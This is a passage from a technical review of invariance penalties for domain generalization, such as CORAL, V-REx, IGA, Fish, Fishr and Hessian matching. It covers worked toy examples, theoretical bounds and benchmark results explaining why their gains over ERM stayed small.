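| Method | Quantity matched | Do labels enter? | Penalty is zero when | Cost compared with ERM | Shift it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL | feature covariances, often also means | no | these are equal in all training domains | 1.4 times the time per step | changes in the spread and correlation of features |
| V-REx | risks | yes | the risks are equal | needs only the risks that ERM computes | anything that makes one domain harder, including label noise |
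| IGA | average gradients | yes | the domain gradients are equal | second derivatives, about $m+1$ times the training time | a change in the best weights |
| AND-mask | signs of the average gradients | yes | no penalty; the update is unchanged when signs agree | one separate gradient per domain | weights that the domains would move in opposite directions |
| Fish | inner product of the average gradients | yes | no fixed target; the term is zero if all domain gradients are zero | about $m$ times the training time | conflicting gradients during training |
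| Fishr | variances of per-example gradients | yes | the variances are equal | 1.9 times the time per step | changes in the error, overall or where a feature is large |
| Hessian and gradient matching | the head's Hessian and average gradient | only through the gradient | both are equal | 2 to 20 times the time per step | changes in the best head or in the curvature around it |

Chen and colleagues measured the times per step on PACS with a small vision transformer, and the estimates for IGA and Fish come from Ramé and colleagues. Such timings depend heavily on the code. For example, Hemati and colleagues found that V-REx took 2.2 times as long as ERM on Colored MNIST, although computing the variance of a few risks takes almost no time.

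### Shape against colour

Let the label $y$, the shape $s$ and the colour $c$ each be +1 or −1, with both labels equally common. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of cases in both training domains. Colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases in one domain and 80% in the other. The loss is the squared error $(y-f)^2$. Predictor A is $0.7c$ and predictor B is $0.5s$, the multiples of colour and shape with the lowest loss on the pooled training data.

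For a predictor $bc$, the risk in a domain is $1-2b\,\mathbb E[cy]+b^2$, where $\mathbb E[cy]$ is 0.8 in the 90% domain and 0.6 in the 80% domain. The domain gradient is $2(b-\mathbb E[cy])$, and the variance of the per-example gradients is $4(1-\mathbb E[cy]^2)$. The same formulas hold for shape, with $\mathbb E[sy]=0.5$. The last column gives the value of $\lambda$ above which B has a lower objective, defined as the average risk plus $\lambda$ times the penalty.

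| Quantity | A, 90% domain | A, 80% domain | B, both domains | $\lambda$ above which B wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk (V-REx) | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 12.2 |
| Domain gradient (IGA) | −0.2 | +0.2 | 0 | 6 |
| Variance of per-example gradients (Fishr) | 1.44 | 2.56 | 3 | 0.77 |
| Variance of the feature (CORAL) | 1 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Second derivative of the risk (Hessian) | 2 | 2 | 2 | none |

A has the lower risk in both training domains, so B can have the lower objective only if the penalty outweighs A's better fit. The variance of A's risks is 0.0196. In the original V-REx formula, which sums the risks instead of averaging them, B has the lower objective once $\beta$ exceeds $0.48/0.0196\approx24.5$. The thresholds of different methods are in different units, so comparing them doesn't show which penalty is stronger. In a test domain where colour agrees with the label in only 10% of cases,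 A's risk is 2.61 and B's is still 0.75.

AND-mask would not move A, which lies in the dead zone between the weights 0.6 and 0.8. CORAL's penalty is zero for both predictors, but not for a network whose features include both shape and colour. In Colored MNIST, shape and colour are independent given the label, so their covariance is $0.5\times0.8=0.4$ in one domain and $0.5\times0.6=0.3$ in the other. But the network can remove this difference by dropping either feature, and dropping shape reduces training accuracy less than dropping colour.

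A predictor that ignores colour can still have a nonzero gradient penalty. The zeros for B in the table assume that the head has no colour weight. If it has one and the weight is zero, the predictions are the same, but the gradient for that weight is −1.2 in the 90% domain and −0.9 in the 80% domain, because using colour would reduce the loss in both. IGA's penalty is then 0.0225 for B, compared with 0.0449 for A. The variances of the per-example gradients for the colour weight also differ, at 1.56 and 2.19, so Fishr's penalty is nonzero too. If Fishr did not subtract the mean gradient, both values would be 3.

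### Which conditions imply which

If the features and the label given the features both have the same distribution in every domain, any head has equal risks across domains. The feature covariances, gradients, gradient variances and Hessians are also equal, because they all depend only on the joint distribution of features and label. Equality of any of these quantities does not imply that the distributions are the same, and the quantities can still differ if only the distribution of the label given the features is the same. Three small cases illustrate these failures.

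In an example from Kamath and colleagues, a feature with the values −1, 0 and +1 has a stable relation to the label, but it is zero in 13% of cases in one domain and 73% in the other. The best predictor in both domains is 0.3 times the feature. Its gradient is zero in both domains because it outputs the true mean label at each feature value, so its errors there average to zero however common that value is. But its risks differ slightly between the domains, its gradient variances are 3.17 and 0.98, and the feature's variances are 0.87 and 0.27. V-REx, Fishr and CORAL therefore all penalize this invariant predictor.

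Suppose each image has two colours, say of the digit and of the background, that are independent given the label. The first agrees with the label in 90% of cases in domain 1 and 80% in domain 2, and the second in 80% and 90%. The best predictor that weights them equally gives each a weight of 0.47, and its risk is 0.34 in both domains, so V-REx's penalty is zero. Fishr's and CORAL's penalties are also zero, because the symmetry between the domains makes the gradient variances and the feature covariances equal. Only the average gradients differ, at −0.2 and +0.2 for the two weights in domain 1 and +0.2 and −0.2 in domain 2. If both colours agree with the label in 10% of cases at test, the predictor's risk is 3.25.

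**Pale and bright colours.** Suppose the colour feature is ±1 for pale colours and ±2 for bright ones, and each kind makes up half of the images. Pale colours agree with the label in 60% of cases in domain 1 and 90% in domain 2, while bright colours agree in 95% and 80%. The best linear weight is 0.4 in both domains, so both gradients are zero, and both risks are 0.6. The IGA, V-REx and CORAL penalties are therefore zero, although the relation between colour and label changes. Fishr's penalty is positive because the gradient variances, which give more weight to errors on bright colours, are 3.6 and 6.48.

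| Case | Stable label relation? | CORAL | V-REx | IGA | Fishr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable feature, changing frequency | yes | positive | positive | 0 | positive |
| Two colours | no | 0 | 0 | positive | 0 |
| Pale and bright colours | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | positive |

Matching the means and variances of gradients together would detect both spurious cases but still penalize the stable feature. Even this combination misses some cases, since V-REx, IGA and Fishr all have zero penalties at ERM's solution to the four-feature problem of Shi and colleagues.

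At weights that are optimal in both domains, Fish's inner product and the gradient of that product are both zero, whether the shared optimum relies on shape or on colour. With a small coefficient on the inner product, Fish therefore cannot move the model away from a spurious shared optimum and can only make training less likely to reach one.

The two-colour case also shows a limit of the standard itself. If the feature extractor adds the two colours into one feature, the label's distribution given that sum is the same in both training domains, so the features appear equipredictive in these data and every matching penalty on the head is zero. Only another training domain, in which the colours don't mirror each other, could reveal the problem.

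### What Hessian alignment proves

Hemati and colleagues prove an upper bound on the transfer measure, a concept from earlier work on transferability. A head's excess risk in a domain is its risk above the lowest achievable there. The transfer measure is the largest amount by which the excess risk in a target domain $T$ exceeds the excess risk in a source domain $S$, among all heads that are nearly optimal in $S$.

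The proof assumes that one head $\theta^*$ is optimal in both domains. It also assumes that both risks are strongly convex in the head's weights, which means that they rise at least as fast as $\tfrac{\mu}{2}\|\theta-\theta^*\|^2$ for some $\mu>0$. A head with an excess risk of at most $\varepsilon$ in $S$ then lies within a distance $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/\mu}$ of $\theta^*$. Both gradients are zero at $\theta^*$, so a second-order expansion leaves only the Hessians:

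$$\text{excess}_T(\theta)-\text{excess}_S(\theta)\approx\tfrac12(\theta-\theta^*)^\top(H_T-H_S)(\theta-\theta^*)\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\,\|H_T-H_S\|_2$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\mu=0.5$ and a distance of 2 between the Hessians, the excess risk in the new domain is at most about 0.04 higher. (The theorem as Hemati and colleagues print it has $2\varepsilon/\mu$ squared, apparently because the proof drops a square root. Chen and colleagues state the consistent form.)

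Since the target is unknown, Hemati and colleagues match the Hessians of the training domains. The theorem does not ensure that the target's Hessian will then match too. It also requires the domains to share an optimum, which is an even larger assumption. For a head on shape alone, the best weight is 0.5 in every domain, and the bound holds. For a head on colour alone, the best weights are 0.8 and 0.6 in training and −0.8 at test, so the theorem does not apply. The Hessian is 2 in all three domains, so Hessian matching has nothing to correct.

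The same is true with cross-entropy, where the head's Hessian does not depend on the labels either. Chen and colleagues give it for one example as

$$(\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top)\otimes zz^\top$$

where $p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities, $z$ is the feature vector and $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. Hemati and colleagues use the factor $zz^\top$ to interpret CORAL, which matches products of features without weighting them by the predictions, as approximate Hessian matching. They credit CORAL's success to this.

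Hemati and colleagues also match gradients, which do contain the labels, to bring the best heads of the domains closer together. They argue that gradients shrink as training converges, while the Hessian still carries information. In a test on PACS with sketches held out, matching both reached 81.4% accuracy, Hessians alone 79.4% and gradients alone 77.0%. The test covers only one held-out domain, and they don't report how much the results varied between runs.

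Chen and colleagues extend the bound to several training domains and drop the shared optimum. Their bound on the transfer measure, up to higher-order terms, is

$$\frac12\max_{i\ne j}\Big[E_j-E_i+\sqrt{\delta}\,\|g_j-g_i\|+\frac{\delta}{2}\|H_j-H_i\|_F\Big]$$

Here $E_i$, $g_i$ and $H_i$ are the excess risk, gradient and Hessian of domain $i$ at a reference head, and $\delta$ grows with the distance of the heads considered from it. IGA reduces the second term and Hessian matching the third. The first term resembles V-REx's penalty, but it uses excess risks, so a domain with noisier labels doesn't raise it. For predictor A the excess risk is 0.01 in both domains, although the raw risks are 0.37 and 0.65. The first term therefore doesn't penalize the invariant predictor on noisy data, where V-REx fails, but it doesn't penalize A either. In this bound, only the gradient term, with a difference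 of 0.4, penalizes the use of colour.

The extension assumes that the target is a mixture of the training domains. Under that assumption, A's risk is at most 0.65 in any target, and B's is 0.75, so a user would do better to keep colour. The reversed test domain of Colored MNIST lies outside every mixture of the training domains. Chen and colleagues argue that mixtures of enough Gaussian distributions can approximate any smooth distribution, but this holds when the components can be chosen freely, and the training domains are fixed. They acknowledge that the mixture assumption may fail or be impossible to check.

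The paper's experiments test its theory only loosely. They use a new method, CMA, which computes the head's gradients and Hessians from exact formulas. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose when the Hessian penalty started at step 4,000, but the gradient penalty started at the same step with 50 times the weight. In the paper's DomainBed runs with test-domain selection, CMA averaged 71.5% and Fishr 71.2%, so exact Hessians added little.

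### A causal model of the same conditions

Zhang and colleagues start from a model of how the data arise, not from the shape of the loss. In this model, core factors, such as the animal in a photograph, determine the label through a mechanism that never changes. Non-core factors, such as the background, also affect the image, and their correlation with the core factors varies between domains. A predictor is causal-invariant if changing only the non-core factors never changes its output.

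They prove that such a predictor generalizes optimally if it also minimizes the training loss and if every core factor in the target domain occurs in the training data. They then derive the penalties as consequences of causal invariance, under the further assumption that core factors have the same distribution in all domains:

- **V-REx:** a causal-invariant predictor has equal risks.
- **CORAL:** a causal-invariant feature extractor gives equal feature distributions.
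- **IGA, Fish, AND-mask and Fishr:** domain gradients are equal if the predictor stays causal-invariant after any small change of its weights.
- **IRM:** the same head is optimal in all domains, if the core and non-core factors also determine the image exactly.

The extra condition for gradients explains the colour weight in predictor B. B ignores colour, but a tiny change to that weight makes it use colour. If the feature extractor has removed colour completely, no change to the head can make the predictor use it. This is an argument for computing gradient penalties on the head only, as Fishr does in DomainBed.

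All these results show that invariance implies a low penalty, but none shows the converse. Zhang and colleagues say that the methods enforce conditions that are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose that in every training domain, all photographs of wolves have snow in them and no photographs of huskies do. A network that detects snow then classifies every training photograph correctly. As its confidence grows, its risks and gradients approach zero in every domain, so the penalties on risks and gradients do not discourage it from relying on snow.

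The assumption of equal core factors can also fail. If one hospital has sicker patients than another, a causal-invariant predictor may have unequal risks at the two. Zhang and colleagues also consider a model in which the label causes the core factors and label proportions vary between domains. In that model, only the feature distributions within each class must match. They point out that the label's distribution given the core factors also varies between domains, so no single predictor is optimal in all of them.

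The main model also excludes Colored MNIST, because it assumes that non-core factors add no information about the label once the core factors are known. In Colored MNIST the colour depends on the label after the random flips, so it carries information that shape doesn't have, and no predictor can both ignore colour and minimize the training loss. Where the model does hold, another of its theorems shows that a sufficiently flexible network that minimizes the ERM training loss already gives the true label probabilities for every combination of core and non-core factors in the training data, so invariance matters only for new combinations, such as a husky in the snow.

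### How many domains are enough

For linear models, Krueger and colleagues' theorem requires three interventions on every input variable. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, assume that training and test domains are random draws from one population and that some classifier in the chosen class has an error of at most $\tau-\alpha$ in every domain, but they make no assumption about how the domains differ. The learner has to find a classifier whose error is at most $\tau$ in all but a small share of the domains.

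The number of domains this takes depends on what Dwork and colleagues call the domain shattering dimension, the size of the largest set of domains that can be shattered. A set is shattered if, for every way of splitting it in two, some classifier has error below $\tau-\alpha$ on all domains in the first part and above $\tau$ on all domains in the second. Dwork and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the required number of domains that grow with this dimension and agree up to logarithmic factors.

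Suppose there are four classifiers: one uses colour, one uses reversed colour, one uses shape, and one always gives the same answer. Across the population of domains, colour agrees with the label in 10% to 90% of cases, and $\tau=0.30$ and $\alpha=0.04$. The domains at 90% and 10% form a shattered set, because the colour classifier does well only on the first, reversed colour only on the second, shape on both and the constant answer on neither. Shattering three domains would require eight patterns of success and failure, which four classifiers can't produce, so the dimension is 2.

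For general classes of classifiers, Dwork and colleagues show that their domain shattering dimension is at most of order $d\log(1/\alpha)$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of data points the class can label in every possible way. Some classes reach that order. Any class that is ordinarily learnable from data points is therefore also learnable across domains. If all domains are similar enough, the domain shattering dimension is 1.

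Their learning rule has no invariance penalty. It minimizes the largest error over the training domains, much like group DRO, and it works because a large enough sample will include the kinds of domain that matter. If one domain in ten reverses the colours and the others are at 90%, this rule picks colour until the sample includes a reversed domain, then switches to shape. A random sample needs 29 domains to have a 95% chance of including one. Colored MNIST has two training domains, at 80% and 90%, and they are not random draws from a population that contains the 10% domain. A penalty can generalize from those two domains to the third only by assuming that the difference between them identifies the feature that will fail.

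## Why the gains over ERM stayed small: tests from 2021 to 2026

By 2022, CORAL and Fish had beaten tuned ERM by about two points on OfficeHome. V-REx and Fishr had beaten it by far more on Colored MNIST, but only when researchers chose hyperparameters using the test domain. Most other gains were small, and several groups have since investigated why.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, suspected that most benchmarks contain only one of two kinds of shift, and that a method suited to one kind may fail on the other. They divide the features that do not cause the label into two sets. The set $\mathcal S$ contains feature values that occur in only one of two domains, such as pencil strokes when the other domain has only photographs. The set $\mathcal T$ contains values that occur in both but relate differently to the label. With $p$ for the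 training distribution and $q$ for the test distribution, they define

$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,\qquad D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz$$

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose colour agrees with the label in 90% of cases in training and 10% at test, and half the digits in each domain are red. Both colours occur in both domains, so the diversity shift is zero. For each colour, the probability of each label changes by 0.8 between training and test, so the correlation shift is $\tfrac12\times2\times\tfrac12\times1.6=0.8$.

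Nobody knows the features $z$ for photographs, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training images from test images, given the label, and estimate the two densities on the features it learns. In the colour example, where the gap in colour agreement is 80 points, the estimate is 0.67. For gaps of 60, 40 and 20 points, the estimates are 0.48, 0.34 and 0.18, each a little below the exact value.

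| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| OfficeHome | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 |
| DomainNet | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| CelebA (hair colour, with gender as the spurious feature) | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| NICO (animals or vehicles, with the setting as the spurious feature) | 0.11 | 0.24 |

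On these figures, four of DomainBed's photograph and drawing datasets have almost no shift of the kind that V-REx and Fishr target. This is limited evidence, because if every learned feature value identifies its domain, $\mathcal T$ is empty and the correlation shift is zero regardless of the labels. A network that learns to separate photographs from sketches will learn such values. The estimates can also be noisy. The one for Camelyon17 has a standard error of 0.80 and exceeds the theoretical maximum of 1.

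Ye and colleagues then trained 16 methods with the DomainBed search procedure, mostly on a pretrained ResNet-18. The table gives accuracy in percent. Diversity shift dominates the first four datasets and correlation shift the last three.

| Method | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 63.3 | 42.6 | 94.7 | 29.9 | 87.2 | 72.1 |
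| CORAL | 81.6 | 63.8 | 38.3 | 94.2 | 30.0 | 86.3 | 70.8 |
| V-REx | 81.8 | 63.5 | 40.7 | 94.1 | 56.3 | 87.3 | 71.5 |
| IGA | 80.9 | 63.6 | 41.3 | 95.1 | 29.7 | 86.2 | 71.0 |
| AND-mask | 79.5 | 62.0 | 39.8 | 95.3 | 27.2 | 86.2 | 71.2 |

OoD-Bench gave each method a point for every dataset where its accuracy was above ERM's error bar and subtracted a point where it was below. No method beat ERM on both the diversity-shift and the correlation-shift datasets. V-REx scored −1 overall on diversity shift and +1 on correlation shift, while CORAL scored 0 on diversity shift and −1 on correlation shift.

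The points exaggerate small differences. On PACS, ERM's standard error was 0.0, so CORAL earned a point for a lead of 0.1 percentage points, although its own standard error was 0.6. V-REx's good result under correlation shift comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where Ye and colleagues chose hyperparameters on the test domain. On CelebA and NICO, V-REx was within 0.6 percentage points of ERM.

CelebA and NICO both have a spurious feature that fails at test, so the type of shift cannot explain those two ties. The reason may be that the training domains are too alike. In the version of NICO that Ye and colleagues built, the setting agrees with the label for 97.6% of images in one training domain and 95.1% in the other, then for only 10% at test. For a classifier that uses only the setting, the squared difference between the error rates in the two training domains is about 0.0006, compared with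 0.01 for a classifier that uses only colour in Colored MNIST. A larger penalty weight could make up for the smaller difference, but not for sampling noise. With 32 images per domain in a batch, the difference of about 2.5 points between the error rates has a standard error of almost 5 points.

Ye and colleagues suggest estimating the two shifts first and then choosing a method to match. The estimates require labelled images from the test domain, which are not available in domain generalization. Researchers still use the distinction to describe benchmarks, as in *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026).

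### Label noise

Colored MNIST also differs from most benchmarks in that a quarter of its images have wrong labels. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) asked whether this noise explains why ERM fails and the penalties succeed.

Their theory concerns a linear classifier with far more weights than training examples, which can memorize any example through irrelevant features. A stable feature predicts the clean label perfectly, and a spurious one agrees with it in a share $\gamma$ of cases. Someone then flips a share $\eta$ of the $n$ labels at random. A classifier based on the stable feature has to memorize the $n\eta$ flipped examples. One based on the spurious feature has to memorize $n(1-\gamma+(2\gamma-1)\eta)$ examples, which is more by

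$$n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$$

With 1,000 examples and $\gamma=0.99$, the counts are 0 and 10 without noise, and 250 and 255 with 25% noise, so noise halves the stable feature's advantage from 10 examples to 5. Gradient descent tends towards the solution with the smallest weights, and each memorized example adds roughly the same amount $C$ to the squared length of the weights. If the stable feature is harder to learn and needs larger weights, the spurious classifier can have the smaller total. Qiao and Low prove that this happens when the squared length of the weights for the stable feature exceeds that for the spurious feature by at least $C$ times the expression above. The expression grows with $n$, so more data makes this failure less likely.

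Qiao and Low hypothesize that V-REx resists memorization because it can put a negative weight on a domain, which pushes the loss there back up when the network starts to memorize its examples. This is only a hypothesis because a network that memorized every example would have zero risk in every domain and so no penalty. In their Colored MNIST runs with 25% noise, ERM ended up fitting 74.5% of the noisy examples, compared with 41.2% for V-REx.

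They ran the methods on DomainBed's code with increasing label noise. In Waterbirds+, their variant of Waterbirds, two training domains contain different shares of birds on the "wrong" background. The table gives percent accuracy on the worst group for Waterbirds+ and on the test domain for the other datasets.

| Method | Colored MNIST, no noise | 10% | 25% | Waterbirds+, no noise | 10% | 25% | PACS, 10% | 25% |
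|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.1 | 77.8 | 39.5 | 81.5 | 64.6 | 50.4 | 82.0 | 74.5 |
| V-REx | 96.7 | 84.1 | 57.8 | 78.3 | 66.6 | 51.9 | 81.4 | 73.5 |
| CORAL | 97.1 | 77.3 | 37.2 | 80.8 | 64.3 | 53.5 | 82.6 | 75.9 |
| Fish | 97.2 | 78.8 | 37.7 | 82.3 | 66.4 | 49.8 | 83.1 | 77.0 |
| Fishr | 97.3 | 82.0 | 67.6 | 79.4 | 62.1 | 53.5 | 81.7 | 74.5 |

Without label noise, ERM does as well as any penalty on Colored MNIST, because shape then predicts the label perfectly and the network doesn't need colour. At 25% label noise, V-REx beats ERM by 18 points and Fishr beats it by 28, though Fishr's standard error is 9.4. CORAL and Fish do no better than ERM.

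The pattern disappears on real images. On noisy PACS, V-REx is 1.0 point behind ERM and Fishr ties with ERM. Fish beats ERM there by 2.5 points at 25% noise, with standard errors of 0.6 and 0.7, although it showed no robustness to noise on Colored MNIST. Qiao and Low selected all these models using data from the test distribution, so a selection rule that disadvantages the penalties cannot be the cause.

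They suggest several reasons. A pretrained network needs fewer training steps, so training can stop before the network memorizes much. The spurious feature may also be no easier to learn than the real one. In CelebA, for example, gender may be harder for a network to recognize than blond hair. The training domains may again be too similar. By their group counts, the background is misleading for 3.4% of images in one Waterbirds+ domain and 6.6% in the other.

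Tuning also makes the results harder to interpret. Their group DRO scores on Waterbirds and CelebA were far below results that others had reproduced, which they take as a sign that the hyperparameter search was incomplete. Their ERM scores were well above those in earlier papers. They also used equal noise in every domain. Unequal noise would be harder on V-REx, because it would then penalize even the correct predictor.

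### Penalties that worsen the fit

A penalty can also lose to ERM because the network fits the training domains less well. Sener and Koltun (2023), in *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk*, noticed this pattern in the WILDS results. ERM beat CORAL in the new domains on seven of nine datasets, but CORAL had the smaller gap between its scores in familiar and new domains on seven of the nine.

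A model that performs badly everywhere also has a small gap between its scores in familiar and new domains, so a small gap alone is not a sign of success. On the molecule dataset OGB-MolPCBA, CORAL scored 18.4 in familiar domains and 17.9 in new ones, against 27.8 and 27.2 for ERM. These scores support the idea that CORAL harmed the fit.

Sener and Koltun's remedy is to minimize the penalty only among models that already minimize the average risk:

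$$\min_\theta\, D(\theta)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \theta\in\arg\min_{\theta'}\ \frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta')$$

A large network can represent many such models, so the penalty can still affect which one training reaches. In practice, the constraint allows the update at step $t$ to differ from ERM's gradient by at most $c/\sqrt t$ on average, for some constant $c$. The penalty can therefore change the direction considerably early in training, but by the end the updates are nearly those of ERM. Sener and Koltun prove that, under this constraint, the average squared gradient of the risk shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ over $T$ steps, so training still converges to a stationary point.

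Solving for the best update exactly would take too much computation, so for each weight the algorithm adds up the positive domain gradients and the negative ones separately. It then picks one of the two sums at random, with probabilities that depend on the penalty's gradient and on the distance from the domain gradients.

They applied this optimizer to CORAL and Fish on seven WILDS datasets, each with its own measure. Higher is better.

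| Dataset | ERM | CORAL | CORAL, constrained | Fish | Fish, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 34.6 | 22.0 | 32.9 |
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 75.2 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | 27.2 | 17.9 | 25.8 | 22.6 | 26.1 |
| FMoW | 32.8 | 31.0 | 33.9 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| Amazon | 53.8 | 52.9 | 53.7 | 53.3 | 53.5 |
| Py150 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 68.3 | 65.6 | 66.5 |
| PovertyMap | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.46 |

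Plain CORAL beats ERM only on iWildCam, while constrained CORAL beats ERM on five of the seven datasets. The constraint recovers most of the performance that plain CORAL loses relative to ERM on OGB-MolPCBA, and nearly all of it on Amazon. Constrained CORAL's leads over ERM are mostly small compared with the variation between runs. On Camelyon17 the lead is 4.9 points, with standard deviations of 4.4 and 6.4.

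On DomainBed with training-domain selection, the constraint raised V-REx from 65.6% to 67.7%, CORAL from 67.5% to 68.2% and Fish from 67.1% to 68.1%, while ERM scored 66.6%. More than half of V-REx's gain came from DomainNet, where its score rose from 33.6% to 41.8%, so excess training risk seems to explain why V-REx had fallen so far behind ERM on that dataset. Even with the constraint, all three methods beat ERM by less than two points.

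It is unclear how much of that lead comes from the penalties. Neither comparison includes a run of the new optimizer with the penalty switched off, and choosing between positive and negative gradients could help by itself. The DomainBed baselines are previously published scores, so the lead also reflects any differences in software and hardware since then. An epoch on Camelyon17 took 72 minutes instead of 19 because the method needs a separate gradient for each domain, so Sener and Koltun trained for fewer epochs.

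The constraint also rules out some of the cases that invariance penalties are meant to handle. In Colored MNIST, a network that ignores colour has a higher training risk than one that uses it, so it violates the constraint. Constrained V-REx scored 52.7% on that dataset, against 51.8% for plain V-REx. Sener and Koltun acknowledge that their method makes no sense when a feature lowers training risk but fails in new domains. They argue that this does not happen in the benchmarks they target, where a single model could do well on all domains.

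### Where the test error arises

A test score does not show whether the feature extractor or the head failed. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms*, split the error in a new domain into four parts by fitting extra heads to a trained network's features:

- **Underfitting:** the model's error on the training domains.
- **Inseparable test features:** the additional error that remains even with the best possible head for the new domain.
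- **Misalignment:** the further error if a single head has to serve both the training domains and the new one.
- **A non-invariant head:** the rest, which arises because training did not find that shared head.

Suppose a model has 5% error in training and 25% in a new domain. The best head for the new domain's features has 12% error there, and the best shared head has 16%. The 25% error then splits into four parts of 5, 7, 4 and 9 points. Calculating this split requires labelled data from the new domain, so it is useful for diagnosing a failure but cannot guide training.

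They applied it to ERM, CORAL, IRM, group DRO and three other methods on two datasets, and found opposite patterns. The first dataset was a variant of Colored MNIST with three digits, which are given different random colours in each domain. All methods, including ERM, learned features that were similar across the training domains but different in the new domain. The error there usually exceeded 80%, which is worse than guessing among three digits. A head fitted to the new domain would have made almost no errors, so the failure came from the poor alignment and the head trained on the other domains.

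The exception was a penalty that makes the features statistically independent of the domain, a stronger condition than CORAL's. At a suitable strength, it reduced the error to 9%, the same as in training.

On Camelyon17, inseparable features accounted for the largest part of the error in well-performing models. The similarity of features across hospitals did not correlate with the error. Even under plain ERM, the features became more alike during training, and the share of errors due to inseparability varied widely between runs. For this dataset, pushing the domains closer together seems useless and possibly harmful.

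Galstyan and colleagues tested whether improving the head would help by freezing the features of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet without labels and training only a linear head. ERM's error on the test hospital fell from 28.7% to 7.7%, and to 7.0% without weight decay, a standard term that shrinks the weights. IRM (8.1%) and group DRO (7.8%) did no better on the same features. A head fitted with the test hospital's labels had an error of about 6.2%, so any invariance method had little left to gain.

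Galstyan and colleagues see this as evidence for protecting rich features from training. But the network with 28.7% error had started from random weights, so either pretraining or freezing could explain the improvement. Ye and colleagues' results favour pretraining. Their pretrained ResNet-18, fine-tuned with ERM and no freezing, reached 94.7% accuracy on Camelyon17. That is 24 points above the WILDS baseline, five times constrained CORAL's lead over it.

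### Choosing models with and without test data

Training-domain selection favours weak penalties, because a network that stops using a predictive feature scores lower on held-out images from the training domains. Researchers disagree about whether test-domain selection is an acceptable alternative.

Ramé and colleagues consider training-domain selection less realistic than test-domain selection and put Fishr's test-domain results first. Ye and colleagues chose test-domain selection for Colored MNIST and CelebA because, when spurious features are present, very high training accuracy often goes with low accuracy in a new domain. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that anyone who deploys a model in a new domain has to evaluate it there, and so will have some labelled examples.

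The same textbook also states the objection that evaluating a model on the new domain already uses that domain, so the task is no longer strictly generalization. It calls benchmarking in this field contradictory because researchers look at the same test domains many times over the life of a method.

Test-domain selection in DomainBed also raises a problem of fairness, because it uses a fifth of the test domain's labelled images, about 500 per domain on PACS. Someone with 500 labelled sketches could train on them instead of only using them to pick a penalty weight, so the natural comparison for a penalty chosen this way would be ERM with those images added to its training set.

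*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examines when training-domain accuracy misleads. On a variant of Colored MNIST, models with higher training-domain accuracy also had higher test accuracy when label noise was low, but lower test accuracy when it was high. A modified version of the FMoW satellite images showed the same reversal under label noise, which disappeared when training stopped before the network had fitted the noisy labels. Where noise is the cause, early stopping could therefore make it reliable to choose models by training-domain accuracy, without any test labels.

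Validating on a held-out domain is the usual compromise, but it does not always help. Galstyan and colleagues measured how accuracy on a validation domain correlated with accuracy on a test domain over the course of training. For CORAL, the correlation was 0.80 on their Colored MNIST variant, but on Camelyon17 there was essentially no correlation for any method.

The selection rule explains most of the results on Colored MNIST but not those on the other datasets. With Colored MNIST excluded, Fishr leads ERM on DomainBed by 0.6 points under either rule, and Qiao and Low found no consistent gain on real images even when they used test data to select models.

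### Information from pretraining

Test information can also reach a model through pretraining. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* points out that a pretrained network carries information from its whole pretraining dataset. A benchmark's "unseen" domain may therefore not be new to the network. Ye and colleagues trained from scratch on NICO for this reason, because its animal and vehicle classes largely overlap with ImageNet's.

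*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) looks for such leakage by comparing linear probing, which trains only a new head on a pretrained network's frozen features, with fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Linear probing beat fine-tuning when the weights came from supervised pretraining on ImageNet's images and class labels. That advantage disappeared for both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer when pretraining was self-supervised and used only the images. Changing the architecture alone did not remove it.

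The paper treats the advantage as a sign that class labels from pretraining leak information about the test domains. It recommends using self-supervised weights or training from scratch, but acknowledges that results from scratch may differ greatly from how a deployed model would perform.

Every method starts from the same weights, so this leakage does not directly favour ERM, but it leaves the penalties less to improve. If pretrained features already work for cartoons, a penalty has few mistakes to prevent. Practitioners have no reason to give up such weights, though, so a method that beats ERM only without them would be of limited use.

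### Whether the benchmarks reward invariance

A benchmark can reward invariance only if a feature that helps in the training domains hurts accuracy at test. In Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label better than shape does whenever it agrees with the label in more than 75% of test images. If colour had agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of test images, the range set by the training domains, every method that removes colour would have lost to ERM.

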